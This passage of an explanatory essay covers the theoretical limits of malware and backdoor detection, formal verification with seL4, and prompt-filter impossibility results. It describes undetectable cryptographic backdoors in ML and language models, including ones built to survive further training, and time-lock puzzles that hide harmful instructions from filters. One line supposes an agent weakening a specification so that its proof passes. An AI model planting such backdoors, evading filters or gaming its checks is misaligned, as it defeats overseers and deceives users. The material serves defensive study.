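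Finally, p does not stay fixed when the infection is text. Zhang and colleagues found that their worm weakened along the chain, mainly because models reworded it. In the virus chain, the rate fell a little at the second meeting and then stayed roughly level. Over longer runs, Papadopoulos and colleagues saw some evidence that the texts were adapting to spread better. The warned agents in their study often cured the agents that tried to infect them. Each cure ends an infection early and reduces c, so a network with enough warned agents could stop an outbreak below the threshold that the formula gives.

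## What inspection cannot decide

No scanner can recognise every harmful program before it runs. If one could, installing it on every machine would prevent worm outbreaks. Proofs of this limit exist for ordinary programs, and related proofs cover trained models and the prompts people send them. Each proof depends on assumptions, and a defender can often avoid the limit by accepting a trade-off.

### Cohen's proof that no virus detector is perfect

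Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, argued by contradiction. Suppose somebody has a perfect detector, D. Given the code of any program, D always finishes, and it outputs "virus" if the program infects others and "clean" if it does not. An attacker can then write a program C that contains a copy of D and works as follows:

1. C runs D on C's own code.
2. If D outputs "virus", C stops without doing anything.
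3. If D outputs "clean", C copies itself into another program.

If D outputs "virus", C never infects anything, so D has raised a false alarm. If D outputs "clean", C is a virus that D has missed. D is wrong either way, so it is not perfect.

Monitoring how programs behave does not avoid the problem. Cohen pointed out that a compiler, which translates programs into a form the computer can run, fits his definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself. Whether a particular run is harmful depends on the input, so a monitor would have to recognise harmful inputs by their appearance, which leads to the same contradiction.

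Cohen thought it was still possible to write a detector for any particular virus. *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (Chess and White, 2000) showed that this is not always possible if the detector must never raise a false alarm. Each copy of the virus in the paper contains a subroutine, which it runs on its own code. If the subroutine outputs "virus", the copy stops. Otherwise it spreads and replaces the subroutine with a randomly generated program. That program could be anything, so for any detector the defenders write, one possible copy contains that detector as its subroutine, and the detector fails on that copy just as D fails on C. Analysts could therefore fully understand a sample of the virus and still be unable to write an exact detector for it.

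Chess and White did not think this mattered much in practice. A scanner could flag every program built this way and be wrong only about copies that stop without spreading, which no user would miss. Real scanners already give false alarms on an enormous number of possible files that will never be on anybody's computer. The practical value of Cohen's theorem, they wrote, is that nobody needs to study a product that claims to detect every virus. Evans (2017) likewise concludes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that defenders have to redefine the problem and look for methods that work well in practice.

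### Rice's theorem

Viruses are only one kind of malware, so a defender may also want to know whether a program ever sends out passwords or deletes files. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can answer such questions for every program. His theorem covers any property of what a program computes, rather than how its code is written, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it.

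The proof uses Alan Turing's earlier result that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually stops. If a detector could always tell whether a program deletes files, we could use it to find out whether any program M that deletes no files itself eventually stops. We would write a new program that runs M and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file exactly when M stops, so the detector's result would show whether M stops, which Turing proved no algorithm can always determine.

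These proofs assume a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle somebody could check them all, but even 1,000 bits of memory have about 10³⁰¹ possible states. Rice's theorem also does not apply to a single calculation by a language model, which always ends after a fixed number of steps. A tester could in principle try every prompt, but there are far too many, so the practical question is whether a much quicker test could find the harmful behaviour. For an agent that can write programs and run them without a time limit, Rice's theorem applies much as it does to ordinary software.

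### Thompson's compiler

Inspectors usually read a program's source code, the version that programmers write, and assume that the executable (the version the computer runs) does the same thing. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how a compiler can break that assumption. The attack in Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, has four steps:

1. Change the compiler's source code so that it recognises the program that checks passwords at login, and makes that program accept a second, secret password.
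2. Add code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both changes into it. This requires a program that can reproduce its own text.
3. Compile the altered source and install the result as the official compiler.
4. Restore the original source code.

From then on, anyone who recompiles the compiler from its clean source gets another backdoored compiler, which puts the secret password into every new login program. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from code they have no reason to trust.

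Cohen (1984) wrote in *Cure of Computer Viruses* that nobody knew whether such a compiler had ever existed, but one had existed since about 1975. The programmer Russ Cox asked Thompson for the code and ran it for *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023). The attack took 99 lines of code and a 20-line script, and it enlarged the compiler from 10,724 bytes to 12,918. Thompson had induced another Unix group to copy the compiler. The group became suspicious because a bug made it grow slightly each time it compiled itself. They eventually stopped the attack from reproducing but, according to Thompson, never found out what the problem was.

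### Wheeler's reply: compile it twice

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test for this attack from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. The simplest case is a compiler A whose makers produced it by compiling its source code s with an earlier build of the same source. The tester also needs a second compiler, T, preferably by different authors:

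1. Compile s with T to produce a new compiler, B₁. Its bytes differ from A's because T translates programs in its own way, but it should behave as s specifies.
2. Compile s with B₁ to produce B₂.
3. Compare B₂ with A, bit by bit.

If A is a faithful compilation of s, compilers with the same behaviour produced both A and B₂ from s, so the two files are identical. If A contains a backdoor that is not in s, B₂ lacks it and the files differ.

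The test works only if T contains no code that would plant the same backdoor in B₂, although T can be slow, faulty or even malicious in ways that do not affect the result. T must interpret the programming language as s requires, and the tester must be able to trust the computer that runs the comparison. The compiler must always produce the same output from the same input. Wheeler found that many organisations could not regenerate their own executables because they had not recorded everything that went into them. Cox got a mismatch only because one of his files had a different name.

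Wheeler proved that the method works under its assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the large industrial compiler GCC and a small one corrupted on purpose. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source, so somebody still has to check the source for malicious code. Even so, Thompson was too pessimistic in concluding that defenders must write everything themselves. To pass the test, an attacker must corrupt two unrelated compilers in the same way.

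The method is much harder to apply to a trained model. The training program would correspond to the compiler, and the data and settings to the source code. A customer would have to repeat the whole training run, at enormous cost, and obtain exactly the same weights. The weights often differ even when the training is honest, because parallel processors can add numbers in a different order each time and so round them differently. A match would also prove little unless somebody could check the data for poison, and there is too much text for anyone to read.

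### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Practical scanners for backdoored models sometimes fail. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors would escape even a better scanner, as long as certain problems in cryptography are as hard as specialists believe.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on all the bank's tests, but the company keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The company could sell this service to applicants.

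"Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. Let h be an honestly trained model and h̃ a backdoored one. For every efficient test T, the difference

|Pr[T(h) = 1] − Pr[T(h̃) = 1]|

must be negligible, where Pr means probability and an output of 1 means that the test reports a backdoor. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. So a test that reports 90% of the backdoored models must also report almost exactly 90% of the clean ones.

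Whether a tester can detect a backdoor depends on how much of the model the tester can see. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a trainer can use a digital signature to hide a backdoor in any classifier from a black-box tester, who can only send inputs and read outputs. The trainer adds a part to the model that treats one piece of the input as a message and another as its signature. If the signature is valid, this part sets the model's output. A tester without the trainer's secret key cannot find an input that triggers the backdoor, because that would require forging a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on at least this assumption.

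A backdoor is much harder to hide from a white-box tester, who has every weight and the training data and, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out, can still run every black-box test. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), the part of the backdoor that checks signatures is easy to find in the weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues achieved white-box undetectability for a simple type of network. It takes an input x and computes

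h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

An honest trainer draws the numbers in each gᵢ at random and then learns the weights wᵢ from data. A dishonest trainer draws each gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, chosen so that gᵢ·k is always close to a whole number plus one half for some secret vector k. Adding k to the input therefore shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term changes sign, and so does the sum, which turns a refusal into an approval.

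Telling the two distributions apart without knowing k is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which also underlie encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The trainer otherwise runs the standard algorithm on the customer's own data, so a proof that it ran correctly would not help the customer unless the proof also covered the random numbers. This backdoor has one weakness that the signature backdoor lacks. Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k, then use k on any other application.

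### How far the result extends to language models

The white-box proof covers networks with a single hidden layer and weights drawn from a known random distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that nobody can write down the distribution of a pre-trained model's weights, so the proof does not apply to such models.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the theory to deeper networks, where the backdoored and clean models can be so nearly alike in distribution that even unlimited computing power could not reliably tell them apart. The paper also describes work from 2024 that extends undetectable backdoors to language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs was the original. This method would turn black-box undetectability into white-box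 undetectability, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* still describes such obfuscation as impractical.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* describes a weaker result for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Researchers built cryptographic operations into the weights so that no one without the key could trigger the backdoor with a feasible amount of computation, even after reading every weight. A tester might notice the unusual operations but could not find the input that triggers the backdoor or see what it would do.

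Planting these backdoors requires control over how the model is built, which an outsider who plants documents on the web does not have. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors from poisoned data would probably be detectable, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) draws the same distinction in its title. The theorems therefore matter most to a customer deciding whether to trust a developer, and much less to a developer worried about poisoned web pages.

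### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor can still try to disable one. Training the model a little more on clean data, the obvious method, can fail completely. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any network can be converted into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same answers but does not change under further training by gradient descent, the standard training method. The attacker can convert the backdoored model this way before handing it over.

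One defence against backdoors adds different random noise to several copies of an input and averages the model's answers. If the noise is much larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, the original and altered inputs give nearly the same average, so the backdoor no longer works. But more noise also makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the amount of noise can design a backdoor that needs a larger change. The method suits images and measurements better than text, where changing a few words at random may change what the user is asking.

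Another option is to prevent the trainer from cheating. The customer supplies the random numbers, and the trainer proves mathematically that it ran the agreed algorithm with them. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The customer must also know which algorithm to ask for, so the method is of little use to someone who hires a company for its expertise.

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two other researchers use known structure in the correct answers. The idea is easiest to see when the correct answer f(x) is a linear function of the input, so that

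f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for any r. The customer picks r at random, asks the model about x + r and about r, and subtracts. If the arithmetic wraps around at some maximum, like the hours on a clock, each question on its own is completely random, so a trigger hidden in x never reaches the model intact. Suppose the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs. Then both answers are right at least 98% of the time, and the customer can repeat the process with new values of r and take the most common result. The customer needs no access to the weights. But the method only works where the truth has a simple mathematical form, and nobody knows of one for the correct reply to an email.

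### Prompts that no filter can recognise

Many developers put a small filter that takes little compute to run in front of a large model to reject harmful prompts. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models no such filter can work.

Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which anyone can create quickly but nobody can solve quickly. The standard version multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, to get N, and hides a message behind the value of

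a^(2^t) mod N,

the remainder after dividing a^(2^t) by N. Someone who knows p and q can shorten the calculation by first reducing the exponent 2^t modulo (p − 1)(q − 1). As far as anyone knows, everyone else has to square a number t times, one step after another, and extra computers don't help.

An attacker hides a harmful instruction in such a puzzle and then hides the puzzle in an ordinary-looking prompt. A program that writes innocent requests makes random choices between words. The attacker uses the digits of the puzzle, which look random, to make those choices. The large model works out the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model does not have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution the prompt looks like any other.

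A filter as powerful as the model could solve the puzzle, but it would need about as much computing power to run, and someone would have to check that the filter itself was safe. Even such a filter fails if the model and the attacker share a secret key. Ball and colleagues also proved limits on filters that rewrite prompts, and on filters that check the model's output when it is hard to judge whether an answer is harmful.

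The theorem shows only that such models exist. Ball and colleagues built their model to look for hidden puzzles, and they accept that its behaviour may be contrived. But they argue that cryptographers have often seen contrived attacks become real ones, citing the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016, which exploited a flaw that had seemed theoretical. For now, the experiments by Nasr and colleagues are better evidence about commercial filters, which failed against much simpler attacks.

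Ball and colleagues conclude that no external filter can make an untrusted model safe, so the model's own judgment has to be sound. This follows for filters that try to recognise harmful text, but not for limits on the model's permissions, which hold whatever instructions a puzzle contains. The proof also requires innocent prompts to vary a great deal, because an attacker cannot hide the puzzle if users can only choose from a short list of fixed requests.

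### Ways around the theorems, and what they cost

Cohen's and Rice's proofs rule out a detector that is right about every program, but they allow a checker whose only errors are rejecting harmless programs. Such a checker accepts a program only if it can establish that the program is harmless. It would reject Cohen's program C, which would then do no damage. It would also reject many other harmless programs, and somebody has to produce evidence for the ones it accepts, of which formal verification is the strictest form. For a large language model, there is no agreed mathematical statement of "harmless" to prove.

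A system can also accept only programs too simple to do harm. Cohen's example is a system that can only display files and so cannot change or infect them. The safetensors format applies this idea to model files by excluding executable instructions. Users lose the missing functions. Cohen thought this loss might be acceptable for mail or a fixed database but not for writing software.

He also noted a limit to this approach. Even if the program that runs BASIC, a simple programming language, is fixed and safe, people can write viruses in BASIC for it to run. As he put it, "information only has meaning in its interpretation". Similarly, a language model loaded from a safetensors file is still open to prompt injection.

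The remaining option is to let unknown programs run but confine what they can reach. Complete isolation stops a virus from spreading between systems, and Cohen considered it the only provably safe policy at the time, but it also prevents people from using each other's work. Partial confinement can fail if it restricts the wrong flow of information. In 1984 Cohen tested a virus on a computer that used the Bell-LaPadula rules, which stop secret information from flowing down to users with a lower clearance. Within 26 hours of computer time, the virus had moved from a lower security level to a higher one without breaking any rule, because the rules allowed programs to flow upwards.

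The Biba rules stop less trusted material from influencing more trusted material. Cohen proposed finer controls. One counts how many times information has passed between users and blocks further sharing above a set number. Another lists everyone who has influenced a file, so a user could, for example, accept a program from one colleague only if a second colleague had also approved it. CaMeL applies a similar idea to agents by labelling values from emails and web pages.

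Tracking influence exactly takes an impractical amount of computation, so real systems must estimate it, and a cautious estimate marks some clean files as tainted. Each new file inherits the taint of everything that went into it. Cohen expected such systems to block more and more legitimate sharing until they approached complete isolation. An agent that labels its notes this way would face the same problem, since a summary of a hundred emails would carry the restrictions of the least trusted sender.

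## What testing and proof can establish before release

Since no scanner can recognise every harmful program, a developer needs other reasons to trust a system before releasing it. The developer can test the system by running it many times and counting the failures, or use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets a written specification. Testing works on any system, including one that nobody understands, but it gives weak evidence about rare failures and even weaker evidence about attacks. A proof can cover every possible input, but only for a property that someone can state exactly.

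### How much a clean test record shows

Suppose a system passes n independent tests, each with the same unknown chance p of failing. The chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that such a record leaves plausible, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Lowering that bound to one in a billion takes about three billion tests without a failure.

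Civil aviation sets a target of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. This isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting the target would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years, according to an estimate cited in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). But nobody can confirm by testing that software meets the target. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the calculation. If a program has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers running 10,000 copies around the clock would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

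Littlewood and Strigini put the point another way. For an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and has watched it run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A thousand hours of testing without a failure therefore justify only 50% confidence that the next thousand hours will also be free of failures. Any greater confidence has to come from something other than the test.

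Repairing faults as testing finds them improves reliability less and less, because testing tends to find the most common faults first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, nearly twelve times as much testing improved the average time between failures less than fourfold. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Laboratory testing before release would not find such a fault, but a million copies running continuously would hit it about 200 times a year.

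Testers can at least apply these methods to modest reliability targets, and industry does. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

### An attacker doesn't pick inputs at random

All these calculations assume that the test inputs resemble the ones the system will receive in use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. An attacker deliberately changes the environment. For example, random tests will almost never include a backdoor's trigger, but an attacker who knows the trigger can make the system fail almost every time.

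A clean test record puts an upper bound on the success rate only for attackers who behave like those in the test. This is why the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues beat defences that had passed fixed tests.

Even a low measured rate gives limited comfort, because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

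The two rates that OpenAI measured for GPT-5.6 Sol, for direct and for stronger injections, give these results:

| Chance per attempt (p) | Attempts (k) | Chance of at least one success | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1,000 | 39% | about 1,400 |
| 3.8% | 100 | 98% | 18 |

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts aren't. It overstates the danger if success depends mainly on the target. Suppose 0.05% of tasks are vulnerable to a certain injection and the rest are immune. An attacker who sends it 1,000 times to an agent doing an immune task will fail every time. The formula understates the danger if the attacker learns from failures, as GPT-Red and the attackers in the study by Nasr and colleagues did, because p then rises with each attempt. Success also carries over between targets that run the same model. An attacker can fail 1,000 times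 on a private copy of an open-weight model, find wording that works, and use it on a stranger's agent at the first attempt.

### What the seL4 proof covers

A proof avoids the sampling problem because it covers all inputs, including the ones an attacker would choose. *seL4*, the paper in which an Australian team reported its proof of an operating-system kernel, illustrates the difference with a single line of code:

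if (x < y) z = x/y else z = y/x

Two tests, one with x = 4 and y = 2 and the other with x = 8 and y = 16, run every part of this line without an error. But the line divides by zero when x = 0 and y = −1, and when x = −1 and y = 0. A person can spot this in one line but can't be sure of spotting every such case in thousands of lines.

An operating system's kernel controls the processor and memory, so a fault in it can cause any kind of damage. The seL4 kernel is a microkernel, meaning it contains only the code that needs that level of control. Device drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. As a result, it has only 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language, which is small enough to meet Anderson's requirement that people be able to analyse the mechanism completely.

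The team described the kernel at three levels. An abstract specification defines what each operation does, an executable specification defines how, and the C code implements it efficiently. The proof links each level to the one above by a relation between their states. Whenever the code can step from a state s to a state s′, and a specification state σ corresponds to s, the specification must allow a step from σ to some σ′ that corresponds to s′. If the code and specification also start in corresponding states, the code can never do anything that the specification forbids.

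The proof assumes that programs running on the kernel can change anything they have access to in any way, so it holds for malicious programs as well as faulty ones. It implies that no program can inject code by overflowing the kernel's buffers, a method attackers have favoured for decades. Later proofs showed that a program cannot read or alter another's data without permission, and speakers at the seL4 Summit 2026 reported extending those proofs to 64-bit Arm processors.

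The original seL4 proof covers about 7,500 lines of C and runs to 200,000 lines, which people wrote by hand and a computer checked. It took about 20 person-years, 11 for seL4 itself and the rest for tools and libraries that other projects can reuse. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, puts the total at about 25 person-years with design and programming included. The team estimated that a second kernel of this kind would take eight person-years, about twice the effort of building one without a proof.

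Comparing the C code with the executable specification revealed 160 bugs. Testing, early use and automatic code analysis had found only 16 of them. Many of the other 144 could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

There is also some outside evidence that software with this kind of proof behaves as proved. The seL4 project quotes researchers who tested compilers with random programs. In about six years of processor time, they found no case where the version of CompCert then under development, a compiler with a correctness proof, produced wrong code. Every other compiler they tested produced wrong code in some cases.

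### What the proof assumes

A proof holds only if its assumptions do. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them:

- about 340 lines of assembly language on Arm processors, and 1,200 lines that start the kernel, are correct;
- the hardware works as described, and nobody has tampered with it;
- no device that can write directly to memory overwrites the kernel;
- for the confidentiality proof, no program learns secrets by measuring how long things take.

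The compiler used to have to be trusted, but for some processors an automatic tool now checks that the compiled program matches the C code. This protects against Thompson's attack on compilers without requiring a second compiler.

An attacker would look for a way to break one of the remaining assumptions. Rowhammer does this by flipping bits in memory that the proof requires to be stable, so a correct kernel can still lose control of a machine with weak memory chips. Timing leaks are another known gap, and researchers in Sydney are still working on a proof that closes it. The list of assumptions is still useful because it replaces a search through thousands of lines of code with a much shorter set of things to inspect, test or buy better hardware for.

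Changing proved software also takes a lot of work, which matters for any product that needs updates. *seL4* reports that one simple new operation took a day to design and program, and less than a week to prove. Another change altered less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions used throughout the proof. Repairing the proof took about a person-year.

### The helicopter that flew under attack

A microkernel does little by itself, so its practical value depends on whether it can protect a large system made mostly of ordinary software. The US defence research agency DARPA tested this in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. One of the programme's vehicles was the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that in 2013, professional attackers hired by DARPA gained enough access to the original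 version to crash it or send it wherever they liked.

Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the computer that manages the helicopter's missions:

1. They moved its existing software, unchanged, into a virtual machine running on seL4. This alone added no security.
2. They divided the software between several virtual machines, with only narrow channels between them.
3. They rewrote the most critical parts, including communication with the ground and encryption, to run directly on seL4. For much of this they used a language that rules out certain programming errors.
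4. They left the camera software in a virtual machine with ordinary Linux, which they expected to have flaws, and made the mission software check all data from it.

In February 2017 the attackers tried again while the helicopter was in the air. DARPA notes that two test pilots were on board. The attackers had all the code and documents, and the engineers had given them full control of the camera's virtual machine. A virus also came in on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect flight safety.

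One failed attack proves little, as Anderson said of tiger teams. Air & Space Forces Magazine went well beyond the evidence in *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* when it called the programme's quadcopter "unhackable" because hackers at the DEF CON conference could not break into it. The helicopter trial is more convincing because a proof backed the claim that seL4 would confine the attackers to the camera software they already controlled.

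The engineers had no proof for most of the system's software, and their argument connecting the kernel's properties to the aircraft's safety was informal. They also left radio jamming out of the exercise. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a type of attack that still threatens drones protected only by the HACMS approach.

Confinement also doesn't stop compromised camera software from sending false data over the route it is permitted to use. On this helicopter, the mission software could check the data. But if a neural network flew the aircraft by interpreting the camera images, an attacker could manipulate the images without crossing any boundary that seL4 enforces. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* says the method yields less when safety depends on large components that have to be trusted, as such a network would be.

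### Bugs in verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems that spread work or data across several computers and found 16 bugs, although each system had a machine-checked proof. Some bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. None was in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Most were in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, and the rest were in specifications and verification tools. For example, a proof may assume that a saved file survives a crash, but the unverified code that saves the file may not guarantee this.

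This supports proof as a method, because the proved parts held up where ordinary code would probably have had bugs. It also shows the need to test the boundaries between proved and unproved code. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool for this, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

Littlewood and Strigini had predicted the trouble with specifications and assumptions. They thought better tools would largely deal with mistakes in proofs, but that no tool could rule out a mismatch between a formal description and the real world. They expected practically complete assurance only for small, well-understood problems, and in 1993 they knew of no case where it had been achieved. seL4 probably succeeded because a microkernel is small and well understood, while a trained neural network is neither.

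### What can be proved about a neural network

Researchers can still prove some things about neural networks. The usual property is that a classifier f has no adversarial examples close to an image x with the correct label y:

f(x + δ) = y for every change δ no larger than ε.

In many neural networks, each unit passes on its input unless it is negative, in which case the unit outputs zero. A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, about 10⁹⁰, and is a linear function within each one. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found a way to rule out most patterns without checking them one at a time. They applied it to networks of this size built for a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved that one of these networks would never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of speed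 and distance. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so the time an exact method needs will probably grow very rapidly with network size in the worst case.

Faster methods are less precise. One tracks only the range of values each unit can take. Suppose a unit computes a − b, where a and b are both copies of a pixel that can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The true answer is always zero, but the method gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2 because it doesn't track that a and b are equal. Such errors build up from layer to layer until the method can't prove anything about the network, even if it is sound. Like the cautious checkers that avoid the limit set by Cohen's theorem, the method errs only by rejecting good candidates.

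Jeremy Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) extended certification to larger networks in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Their method works like the noise defence against backdoors, except that it takes the network's most common answer instead of the average. If one answer is far more common than the others, no small change to the image can alter the result. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, they certified correct answers for 49% of test images against any change of total size below 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over a typical input image, a change of that size moves each value by about a third of a step on a 255-step brightness scale. Each certificate relies on sampling, so it has up to a 0.1% chance of error, and it takes about 100,000 runs of the network per image. Later work raised the 49% considerably, but still for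 changes of this size.

None of this transfers easily to prompt injection. The exact methods are far from able to handle a model with billions of weights, and text has no natural ε.

### Why "cannot be manipulated" has no specification

Even a faster prover needs a statement to prove. *seL4* notes that proving its kernel "secure" would first require a formal definition of the word, which depends on the application.

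Let a(u, d) be the action an agent takes when the user requests u and the agent reads outside data d. The strictest definition of an agent that cannot be manipulated is

a(u, d) = a(u, d′) for all d and d′.

Requiring that nothing an agent reads can change what it does rules out every indirect injection, but it also rules out most useful work. For example, an assistant that met this requirement couldn't use the amount on an invoice to decide how much to pay.

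A weaker definition lets the data affect some parts of an action and not others. CaMeL does this when it lets an invoice supply the total in an email but not the recipient's address. A proof is possible when an action can be divided this way. But an agent that books hotels has to let the hotels' pages influence which one it pays. A specification would need to allow honest descriptions and forbid manipulative ones, and nobody has defined that distinction mathematically. People disagree about where it lies, as disputes over advertising show.

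### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think proof should nevertheless be the basis of AI safety. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) put the case most strongly in *Provably Safe Systems*, whose subtitle calls such systems the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They argue that finding a proof can be very hard but checking one is easy, so people could let a powerful, untrusted AI write both a program and a proof that the program is safe, then check the proof with a small program they trust. No AI, however clever, can produce a valid proof of a false statement. Tegmark and Omohundro also want hardware that runs only programs with the required proof.

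Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) developed a broader version with three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be absolute or an upper limit on the probability of harm. They argue that tests alone cannot give enough assurance for a system whose failure would be catastrophic, which agrees with Butler and Finelli's arithmetic.

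Dickson (2024) replied to this line of work in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He accepts that proofs about programs work, but objects that a proof is about symbols, so it supports a claim about the physical world only as far as the world model is accurate. For the threats that worry people most, such as an AI that helps to design a pathogen, the model would have to cover human biology, which nobody can simulate in enough detail. Even a good model would need accurate measurements of the starting conditions. He doubts that AI will remove these obstacles soon, since they come more from a lack of data about the world than from a lack of mathematical skill. He adds that a proof about a physical device applies only while the device matches the description in the proof, so somebody has to inspect each device to make sure it still does.

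The developers of seL4 accept Dickson's main premise, stating that there will always be assumptions about the physical world that other methods have to validate. But the helicopter's engineers could benefit from a proof without a model of the world, because they needed to know which programs could send commands to the flight computer, and that question is entirely about software.

Much therefore depends on how many dangerous outcomes developers can prevent by restricting what a system can access. A program that has been proved correct can stop an agent from sending messages to unapproved addresses, whatever the agent has read, but it can't establish that the permitted messages are harmless. To establish that, Dalrymple and colleagues would need the kind of world model that Dickson thinks is unattainable, at least outside narrow and well-measured settings.

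### Proofs written by AI

The old objection that formal verification costs too much has weakened a great deal since late 2025. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, from the developers of F* (a programming language with a built-in proof checker), dates the change to the arrival of models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, used as coding agents. It reports that agents wrote a garbage collector (software that frees unused memory) for the language OCaml, with more than 100,000 lines of code and proof, that can replace the existing one in OCaml 4.14.0. Agents also built a formally verified implementation of TLS 1.3, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. It is similar in size and can exchange data with the widely used OpenSSL.

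People spent about 20 person-years on the 200,000-line seL4 proof, though line count is a poor measure because a long proof may just be clumsy. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports that a language model combined with conventional proof tools proved up to 77.6% of theorems taken from seL4. This result is less impressive than it may appear, because people had already done a large part of the work by deciding which theorems to prove and in what order. The seL4 proofs have also been public for years, so the model may have seen some of them in training.

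Using the agents also involves delays. *Formal Proof with LLMs* (Kaliszyk, 2026) reports that stubborn models sometimes sent the proof search out of control, and that the computer took a long time to check the results.

A correct proof of the wrong statement is a greater risk than a wrong proof, which the checker rejects whoever wrote it. The F* developers warn that agents can produce software faster than people can review it, and that somebody still has to check "that what is proven matches what is intended". An agent that struggles to prove a property might weaken the specification until the checker accepts the proof.

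If proofs took less work, developers could prove the connecting code as well, which could remove some of the gaps that Fonseca and colleagues found. Engineers are already proving device drivers for seL4, although they have found that manufacturers' descriptions of the devices are often wrong or incomplete. Updates may also become easier. If an agent can repair in a day a proof that once took a person-year, developers can change the software without giving up the proof. That would matter all the more because AI also makes it easier to find flaws in software already in use.

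Regulation may give developers another reason to use formal verification. June Andronick of the seL4 Foundation reported at the seL4 Summit 2026 that the drafters of a European security standard for operating systems had accepted her three proposals to include it. Before that, the maker of a formally verified kernel would still have had to produce weaker evidence, such as the output of a tool that searches for memory errors. The draft includes three kinds of proof, all of which seL4 already has: that the code meets its specification, that programs cannot alter data without permission, and that they cannot read data without permission.

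## How quickly flaws are exploited and how slowly they are patched

Very little software has a proof like seL4's. Developers of other software, including most of the programs that run AI models, look for flaws after release and send out patches. A patch protects a machine only if the owner installs it before an attacker uses the flaw.

### One flaw from discovery to repair

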